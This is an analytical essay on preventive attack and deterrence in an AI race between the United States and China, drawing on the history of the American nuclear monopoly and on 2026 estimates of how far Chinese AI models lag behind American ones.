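An attack on a rival's AI project is more likely to delay it than to end it. *Against racing to AGI* finds it implausible that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, although it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while. A delay may still be worthwhile if the follower can use it to catch up or negotiate. But the leader will also use the time, probably to better protect its next project, and will have a new reason to see the follower as an enemy.

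Better protection of AI projects can make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if these projects became very hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. States might be less willing to strike another country's territory than to carry out limited sabotage, so the leader might continue its project, doubting that the follower would ever carry out the threat.

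Mueller notes that protection against attack is expensive and has to cover many targets, since an attacker can choose whichever remains weak. Protection also deters poorly if an attacker loses almost nothing by trying. In the calculation above, a small s doesn't discourage an attacker whose C is even smaller. C is most likely to be that small in covert action, where the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible and therefore unable to retaliate.

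The follower can also respond by stealing or copying the leader's work. Mueller suggests that China might be content for American companies to reach advanced AI first, expecting to put the technology to better use, in which case attacking them would be counterproductive. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the leader. If spies can get into its project, rivals will keep pace, and if they can't, rivals may turn to force. Strict security could also require the leader to concentrate its work in fewer places, which would make a single attack more damaging.

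### Would a follower risk war with a nuclear power?

Data centres have already become targets in war. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, and attacking the American or Chinese mainland would be far riskier.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status could already lead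 to war between China and the United States.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might hope to keep the fighting limited. Since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange, the attacker could reason that the victim would absorb a conventional strike or a cyberattack rather than escalate. But the victim might believe it was about to lose its only protection against domination, and would then have less reason for restraint than the attacker expects.

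In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios in which AI might lead to preventive war. They concentrated on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judged war to be unlikely in absolute terms, and found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from obtaining one.

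This finding shifts some of the concern from the follower to the leader. One plausible reason is that a state with the only AGI already knows what the technology can do and may have new means of using force, whereas a follower would have to attack a stronger rival based on a prediction. If the follower expects to be attacked once the leader has AGI, it has more reason to act before then.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, identifies four things that affect the risk: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, the losses it would bring the attacker, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. It considers an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage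 to last. The same beliefs motivate a race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern from crisis exercises at RAND, where participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response.

### Can the leader convert its lead in time?

Conversion time, the delay between a breakthrough and a usable weapon, gives a nuclear-armed follower a chance to protect its forces. Suppose the leader makes a breakthrough that would yield a decisive weapon after 24 months of engineering and production. The follower learns of it in month 3 and needs 15 months to protect its forces. It is ready in month 18, six months before the leader can use the weapon, even if it is still far from building one itself.

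Now suppose AI speeds up engineering and cuts the leader's conversion time to 9 months, while the follower still needs 15. The follower is exposed from month 9 to month 18, and it has only the six months between months 3 and 9 to attack before the weapon is ready. The follower's alarm should therefore depend on how quickly it can defend itself compared with how quickly the leader can convert. A large capability gap matters less if the leader's factories are slow.

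Fearon, whose earlier work explained preventive war, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even superintelligence is unlikely to make a nuclear power safe to attack. The leader would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. A strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent likely to succeed, the strike would have only a 37 percent chance of success. Fearon doubts that an AI system could estimate the odds reliably, because however well it reasoned, it would lack the necessary information.

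The rival can also make the task harder by dispersing and hiding its forces, adding decoys, isolating its command systems from outside networks, and making some choices at random. It can respond to better missile defences by developing weapons that avoid them, as Russia appears to have done after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting such defences. Fearon thinks many of these countermeasures are available to a state without advanced AI.

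He uses North Korea to show how much protection a small nuclear force can give. The country has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. In his view, nuclear weapons turned serious conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, where the outcome depends on how much risk each side will accept. An AI boom that multiplied the leader's economy would not let it conquer such a state.

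If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower has much less reason to fear a widening lead. He concludes that neither intensive racing nor preventive attack is worth the danger. His view also weakens the case for racing that Katzke and Futerman criticise, because that case assumes, as they do, that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence.

Fearon expects AI to matter in conventional war. For example, if China got better targeting first, it might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that AI could weaken some existing nuclear forces, and that restoring them would be costly and could create new dangers. He expects countermeasures to succeed eventually, but the time they take would matter most if the lead were widening quickly.

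### Replies to Fearon

Fearon's argument is about what AI can do, but leaders decide whether to attack based on what they think it can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis. Fearon acknowledges this risk. He expects that a leader who believed AI had made a first strike more effective would probably not plan one in cold blood, but that mutual fear could lead to an attack during a crisis. The only remedy he sees is to make nuclear forces harder to destroy.

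Rendall and colleagues also doubt that people can predict the limits of a mind far more capable than their own. They compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon doubts whether anyone can usefully define superintelligence, and they reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. These arguments are good reasons not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but they don't show that a disarming strike would be possible. His case relies partly on limits that apply to any mind. For example, no mind can predict a private coin toss without the necessary information.

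He also anticipated part of this reply. He argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, policymakers could imagine endless threats and defend against none of them. Racing for such powers would also make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with them.

Nuclear weapons may not protect the follower from every kind of subordination. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes states that fear being subjugated economically and technologically as well as militarily. A follower could be safe from invasion and still lose its export markets, its influence over its neighbours and its best scientists. It probably would not risk war over such losses, but it might well consider sabotage.

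A follower may also want to stop the leader's project because it expects the leader to lose control of it, and a secure nuclear force does not remove that fear. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument could therefore be partly right even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence. The leader would then need to convince the follower both that its work was safe and that its intentions were peaceful.

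### What could reassure the follower?

Mueller suggests that states can avert preventive attacks by protecting their projects, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurance and rewards. His rewards include openness and agreements to share technology. If the lead is widening, an offer to share later has the same weakness as any other promise by the leader. Benefits the follower receives now and can keep, such as chips already installed in its own data centres, are more convincing, though they also help the follower compete.

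The leader could also choose not to build weapons designed to neutralise the follower's nuclear forces. If those forces remain secure, the follower needs to rely less on the leader's promises. But the leader may be reluctant to give up missile defences that also protect it against other countries, and the follower might suspect the leader of developing weapons of this kind in secret.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whether the race speeds up or slows down, and it doesn't depend on the United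 States staying ahead.

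## What the American nuclear monopoly did and did not achieve

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union was hostile and working to catch up, so the period is a good test of what a temporary lead is worth. The theory of closing leads suggests that American leaders should have wanted either to make their advantage permanent or to trade it for something that would outlast it. They attempted a trade in 1946, but it failed. Some Americans argued for war, most openly just after the monopoly had ended, but no president chose it.

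In the 1950s the United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but it no longer had a monopoly. *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) puts the Soviet stockpile at 25 weapons in 1951, compared with more than 400 for the United States, and at 120 in 1953, compared with 1,169. The ratio fell from about 17 to one to about 10 to one in two years, even though the numerical gap more than doubled.

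### A monopoly with few bombs

The United States had very few bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The official counts below come from the Department of Energy's 1994 release, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
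| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher counts, such as 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948. The two series may refer to different points in the year, which would make a large difference because the stockpile was more than tripling annually. Even the lower counts overstate how many bombs were ready to use in the early years. When the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman in April 1947, it did not have one fully assembled bomb.

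The bomb took a long time to convert into military power. The United States had mastered the technology by July 1945, but it needed about four more years to build an arsenal that matched its war plans, and by then the Soviet Union had a bomb too. The American stockpile grew almost sevenfold between 1949 and 1953, after the monopoly ended. The early bombs were also small by later standards. One hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1954 released 15 megatons, more than the entire 1950 stockpile could.

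American planners did not think atomic bombs could win a war by themselves. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that they expected to use them much as they had used ordinary bombs against Germany and Japan, on refineries, aircraft factories, railways and power plants. Pincher, the first plan for a war with the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946, called for an immediate air offensive from bases in Britain, Egypt and India while the United States mobilised for an invasion. The planners hoped the bombing might make the invasion unnecessary, but they did not count on it.

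In May 1949 a military committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would do. The committee expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without defeating the country, and thought the attack might even unite the population behind the government. It saw speed as the bomb's main benefit, since nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

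Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes the war plan that followed, which the Joint Chiefs approved that December. The Chiefs assumed that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe whatever the bombers did. The Western allies would try to hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back onto the continent as they had in 1944. The fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that planners in Moscow pictured the war similarly. At the height of its monopoly, then, the United States could do terrible damage to the Soviet Union but could not stop the Soviet army from occupying the countries that the United States most wanted to protect.

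### How long people expected it to last

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project that built the bomb, thought in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to make one. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the research for the government, had written in September 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could reach the American position in three or four years. In June 1945 a group of project scientists under James Franck estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the existing American head start, but eight to ten to draw level if the United States kept working.

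The scientists were right about how soon the Soviet Union would build its first bomb. The Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, a much longer lead than the few months that separate today's AI rivals. Groves had based his estimate on the belief that the United States and Britain controlled nearly all the world's good uranium ore. The scientists had reasoned that anyone could learn the physics, and that after Hiroshima everybody would know a bomb was possible.

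American intelligence analysts reasoned more like Groves, and their forecasts became less accurate over time. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, but by December 1947 they doubted that it could come before 1953. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was remotely possible and mid-1953 most likely. About six weeks before the first Soviet test, the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949) still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

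The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate the Soviet uranium supply. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. So much calcium of that purity had no use except in making uranium metal, and the amount implied that Soviet plants could be making as much as 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts knew this but set it aside because prewar geological surveys indicated that Soviet ore reserves could not support a programme of that size. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

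Espionage explains part of the analysts' error. Burr (2009) estimates that spying on the American programme saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the first Soviet test would probably have come between the summers of 1950 and 1951, still about two or three years before the date analysts thought most likely. The Soviet Union also learned from what the United States had published about the project, and from German scientists who went to work there after the war.

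The Soviet government tried to keep its first atomic test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear program. It didn't know that American aircraft were carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. One aircraft picked up traces of the explosion on 3 September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts who had not heard about the test produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

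These forecasts removed much of the urgency that the theory would predict. In 1946 the Soviet government set a target of about the start of 1948 for its first bomb, which it missed by twenty months. So when negotiations began that summer, the Soviets hoped to end the monopoly in a year and a half, while the Americans had been hearing estimates that ranged from three or four years to twenty.

### The Baruch Plan as a bargain

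In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, Truman's representative, presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. Much of it came from a report completed in March by a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and a panel led by David Lilienthal, a public administrator. The committee and panel proposed that an international authority should own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to large reactors. This would make cheating easier to recognise, because any large reactor outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. If a government seized the authority's plants on its territory, other governments would see it happen and have time to respond before that government could build an arsenal.

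Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. Acheson thought this addition pointless, since punishing a great power would mean going to war with it, with or without a vote. The addition also gave the Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted in the United Nations, a strong reason to object.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first sign a convention banning atomic bombs, and those that had any would destroy them within three months. Controls would come afterwards.

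| | American plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes charge of uranium and dangerous plants, in stages | All countries ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up once the controls are working | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Inspection | The authority's staff work and inspect inside every country | None in the first proposal; in 1947, periodic visits to declared sites |
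| Violations | Punishment that no veto can block | Each country punishes its own violators, and the veto stays |
| Position if the deal collapses halfway | The United States still has its bombs and knows where the Soviet facilities are | The Soviet Union still has its secret programme, and the United States has no bombs |

The last row shows why neither side could accept the other's order. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to stop its own programme and open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Foreign inspectors would learn the location of mines and factories that American bombers might one day attack. The Soviet Union would then have to rely on the United States to agree later that the controls were good enough for American disarmament. Even if the United States destroyed its bombs, its engineers would still know how to make more, and Soviet engineers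 would have given up the chance to learn.

The Soviet proposal instead put the risk on the United States, which would lose its most important weapon at the start and have no means of checking what was happening inside a closed country with a much larger army in Europe. Sincerity on both sides would not have solved this commitment problem.

The commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no effect without Soviet agreement.

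Historians disagree about whether the United States meant the plan to succeed, but there is good evidence that the offer was serious. The United States proposed to give up its bombs, put its uranium industry under international ownership and share what it knew, a large concession for a country that believed it might be years ahead. Acheson and Lilienthal had worked out the technical side in detail with scientists who wanted an agreement.

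Critics of the Baruch Plan point out that it would have preserved the American monopoly until the last stage while ending the Soviet programme near the beginning. Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. That month, the American navy set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll while the delegates were negotiating. Baruch also refused to compromise on the veto provision, the part of the plan that Moscow was least likely to accept and that Acheson considered useless.

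The terms alone do not show whether the American offer was sincere. The United States would have insisted on keeping its bombs until controls were working whether it feared Soviet cheating or never meant to give the bombs up. Soviet leaders faced the same problem at the time and could learn little about American intentions from the offer. But a more generous offer would probably have failed as well. Stalin had ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and he was unlikely to abandon it when he hoped for a bomb within eighteen months. He would concede less to end the American monopoly by agreement if he expected it to be short.

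By 1950 American officials had become more doubtful about any agreement to control atomic energy. In April of that year, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy produced by a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department, argued that effective control would require the Soviet Union to open itself up so much that its whole system would have to change. It also warned that giving up atomic weapons would disarm the United States more than it would the Soviet Union. Moscow might sign for that reason and then invade Western Europe with its conventional forces, leaving the United States to fight a war while racing to rebuild its bombs.

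The bomb made up for a weakness elsewhere in American defences, so the United States could not safely trade it away without other concessions. Nitze's group therefore wanted any agreement on the bomb to include limits on conventional forces, and perhaps a Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe. Even if the Kremlin accepted limits on both kinds of weapons, the group wrote, the United States would have to consider carefully whether it could agree.

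### What leverage did the bomb give?

American officials had hoped that the bomb would make Stalin easier to deal with, and Truman believed it would help. But at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945, the first after Hiroshima, the Soviet delegation was more stubborn than before. Holloway explains this as a deliberate policy, which Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness". Stalin feared that the United States would use the bomb to pressure him, and he thought that any concession would look like weakness and invite more demands.

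The monopoly did not dislodge the Soviet Union from Eastern Europe, but the United States hardly tried to use it that way. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that the American government had accepted Soviet domination of the region by the end of July 1945, days before Hiroshima. It was not willing to fight over countries that the Soviet army already occupied, and it concentrated on keeping the Soviet Union out of Western Europe. Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons during the monopoly. As late as 1950, the National Security Council paper acknowledged that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements. Eastern Europe is therefore weak evidence that nuclear threats fail, and does more to show that the state with the lead may be unwilling to make them.

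During its monopoly, the United States came closest to making a nuclear threat in the Berlin crisis. In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western sectors of the city, and in July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but the aircraft sent to Europe could not carry atomic bombs. Holloway considers the deployment the most open use of the bomb to support American diplomacy in these years. The United States and Britain meanwhile supplied the city by air, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

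The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin. It may have helped discourage Soviet forces from shooting down the supply planes, but the Soviets had other reasons to avoid a war, and the airlift itself succeeded. It is therefore hard to say how much the American bombers contributed.

The bomb seems to have had more effect on what the United States would promise its allies. Western leaders saw it as offsetting the Soviet army, and Holloway thinks it gave Americans the confidence to commit to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. This may have been the most lasting American gain from the lead, since the alliance has long outlived the monopoly. Holloway also finds that the bomb made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but less willing to compromise, which made relations more tense than they would have been without it.

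If the American monopoly had been restraining Stalin, he should have become bolder once he had the bomb too. Burr sees this boldness in Stalin's decision to support North Korea's invasion of the South, which began in June 1950. Holloway gives more weight to the communist victory in China, and the dates support him. On 24 September 1949, almost four weeks after the first Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told North Korea not to attack. Stalin changed his mind only in January 1950, when he still had material for no more than a handful of bombs, and he told the North Korean leader that the Chinese communists could now give more attention to Korea.

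In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behavior. Threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. They suggest that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking something, such as territory, and that using them over a limited demand would do the threatening state so much political damage that the target doubts the threat.

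In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig studied 52 observations from crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get what it wanted. In *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal used a large data set of international crises and found that nuclear states tended to prevail over opponents without nuclear weapons, but had no such advantage over other nuclear states.

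The three studies define success differently. Sechser and Fuhrmann count a success only when the target gives in to a demand, while in the other two studies a state can also win a crisis by defending what it already has. Kroenig's data also contain far fewer crises than observations, because he counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. A few unusual crises could therefore affect his result substantially.

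None of this evidence bears very directly on 1945 to 1949. Kroenig's sample cannot include any crisis from the monopoly years, because it covers only crises between nuclear powers. Beardsley and Asal's comparison between nuclear and non-nuclear states is the closest match, but most of their cases come from later decades, when nuclear states had more weapons and better ways of delivering them. The historical record fits a modest version of all three findings. The bomb helped the United States hold positions it was already defending, but did little to make the Soviet Union give up its own.

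### The debate about preventive war

Some well-known people supported using the monopoly before it ended. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who voiced the logic of a preventive war. In the years after 1945, Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and threaten war if it refused. He expected the threat to be enough. Stalin's response to much milder pressure suggests that it might not have been, and the West would then have had to fight or back down. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked on the bomb and later advised the government on nuclear weapons. *Life* magazine reported after his death that in 1950 he had favoured bombing the Soviet Union that same day rather than the next.

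Gentile finds similar thinking inside the armed forces. A board evaluating the Bikini tests, chaired by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in 1947 that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack. The board wanted the United States to revise its definition of aggression so that the country could strike an enemy that was preparing to attack. The Joint Chiefs marked these passages for Truman's attention. They didn't argue against the change, but told him that it was a political decision for the president.

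Gentile's evidence shows that senior officers considered preventive war a respectable subject, but not that they expected to fight one. Much of what they wrote concerned striking first against an enemy already preparing to attack. That is pre-emption, which requires a much less speculative judgement than starting a war because a rival will be stronger in five years.

The most public calls for preventive war came in the summer of 1950, a year after the Soviet test and soon after the Korean War began. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews told an audience in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post. Truman later wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

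A state that wants to act before its monopoly ends should be most tempted just before the end. American leaders could not feel that temptation in 1949, because they thought their monopoly would last for years. After the Soviet test, attention turned to when the Soviet Union would be able to devastate the United States, which Nitze's group thought might be in 1954.

NSC 68 considered a deliberate war before that date and rejected it. On military grounds, it argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that Soviet armies could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. A long struggle would follow, in which Western Europe would suffer worst. It also warned that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and "morally corrosive", that allies would doubt its justice, and that the victors would struggle to build a stable international order. It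 made an exception for a counter-attack against a blow already on its way.

Nitze's group recommended a rapid military build-up. The American economy produced $255 billion in 1949, about four times the Soviet output of about $65 billion. The group hoped to use this advantage to delay the dangerous date and so extend the American lead. They expected the Soviet Union to give ground gradually once the West was strong enough.

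Trachtenberg argues that Nitze and Acheson, by then secretary of state, hoped to build such an overwhelming advantage that the United States could push the Soviet Union back without fighting, rather than just contain it. This plan also depended on conversion time. Truman's government decided on large-scale rearmament in late 1950, but it took two years to transform the military balance. By then Truman was about to leave office, and Acheson no longer had time to use the strength he had wanted.

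In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), whose title refers to the American nuclear advantage, Trachtenberg argued that the changing balance strongly influenced American policy between 1949 and 1954. The government was cautious about widening the Korean War while it felt weak, and became more willing to take risks once rearmament had improved its position. On this reading, the shift in power affected how boldly the United States acted, even though it never led to the war that the theory warns about.

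American officials were not sure that delay hurt the Soviet Union in the way the stockpile figures suggest. In November 1950 the CIA estimated that Soviet strength relative to the West would peak in about 1952, and that Moscow might deliberately provoke a war around then, even though the United States had hundreds of atomic bombs and the Soviet Union very few. The CIA's concern makes sense only if Soviet conventional forces were a large part of the balance. Each side could plausibly believe that only the other had a reason to hurry.

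Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, was more willing than Truman to think about using nuclear weapons. That February he told the National Security Council to consider tactical atomic weapons in Korea. In September he wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union became unbearable, the United States might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment it could choose. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat.

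Eisenhower rejected preventive war. He told reporters in August 1954 that he would not seriously listen to anyone who proposed it, and the security policy he approved in January 1955 explicitly ruled it out, along with acts intended to provoke war. Trachtenberg writes that by the end of 1954 the government had settled for an essentially defensive strategy. Near the end of Truman's presidency, Nitze had already complained that American policy was turning the country into a hedgehog, which nobody would want to attack but which rivals further away had little reason to fear.

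### Why the United States held back

A shortage of bombs is a good explanation for American restraint until about 1948, when the United States had 50 bombs, fewer than the number of cities on the list the military committee examined a few months later. Restraint in the later years must have another explanation, because by 1953 the United States had more than twenty times as many bombs and still did not attack.

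Soviet conventional forces are a better explanation for the whole period. They let the Soviet Union threaten America's allies without any atomic bombs. For much of this time the Western allies could not have held Western Europe, which was in effect a hostage. In terms of Powell's inequality, fighting was worth much less to the United States than a nuclear monopoly would suggest. As the Soviet stockpile grew, the allies' cities also became vulnerable to atomic attack, so a war would still have done the American side serious damage despite the later, larger American arsenal.

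Moral and political limits are harder to measure, but they were real and not just an excuse for military weakness. Truman always defended the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet Holloway finds that he did not want to use the bomb again and never seriously considered it in Korea. When he gave reporters the impression in November 1950 that he might use it, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington for reassurance. The best evidence comes from people who disliked these limits, since they would probably not have complained about limits that did not restrict them. In 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles complained that the public put atomic weapons in a special category, and agreed that they would somehow have to destroy what Eisenhower called the "tabu" on using them.

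Truman's advisers did not think a quick, certain victory was possible, so we cannot know how much these scruples would have mattered if it had been. The officials who considered preventive war also had no convincing plan for what would follow it. To make its advantage permanent, the United States would have had to stop a vast, ruined and hostile country from ever building bombs, probably by occupying it for decades. In June 1954, Eisenhower asked a group of senior officers what the civilised world would do with a devastated territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with no government and no communications.

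## How quickly leads in AI erode, compared with the nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but leads in AI last months. By most measurements made in 2026, the best Chinese models could do roughly what the best American models had done three to eight months earlier. The gaps between the leading American companies were even smaller.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

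Most testers estimate the gap by giving many models the same tasks, combining each model's results into a score, and finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. This measures Gan's calendar lag, not the time lead.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many standard tests into a single index that goes back to 2023. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own set of tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag is a fair guide to how far China is behind.

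Two other estimates cover only hacking ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports results from 70 tests of narrow cyber skills run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index of cyber capability.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
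| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber skills only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

China's lag in AI may now be growing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months as Chinese companies struggled with export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

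Gaps measured in points or percentages vary much more. Qi (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models in the lead again?"), gives recent scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. Yet in October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, had put the gap at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. In April, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), in The Next Web, gave Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent.

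Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index before late October, when Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for every generation of models, since each test reflects the period in which it was made. If the leader scores 97 percent on an old test and the follower scores 94 percent, the gap is only 3 points, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes, and a harder test might show a much wider gap.

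An 18-point gap and a 93-day lag could both be right if the best American models improved very quickly during the autumn, because a follower only three months behind would then be much less capable.

Beliefs about the lead can change even faster than the lead itself. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline reflected a real shock, because American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

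A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published joint tests of K3's hacking ability, with very different results. The testers gave K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into an attack that let it run any code it liked, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

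These tests were preliminary and covered only one kind of skill, and K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. They still suggest that a follower can lag further behind on long, difficult tasks than on short ones. Clark reports the same pattern in UK AISI's earlier results. In a single week in July, a negotiator could have found credible evidence that the lead was almost zero and credible evidence that it was many months.

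### The gap between companies

The leading companies are closer together than the two countries. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 on its index in mid-July, up from two in early June. The top three models, including the Chinese model Kimi K3, came from three different companies and were within three points of one another. In the December scores, the top three are again within three points, but all are American. The two sets of scores come from different versions of the index, so only the closeness at the top is comparable.

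Several companies therefore share the American lead. If one slowed down, an American competitor would probably overtake it well before a Chinese company did.

### What released models leave out

Most of these comparisons use released models, but a company's strongest model may still be unreleased. A comment in the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* gives an example from early 2026. Anthropic already had its model Mythos in February but didn't give selected partners access until April. The commenter thinks Moonshot, by contrast, probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

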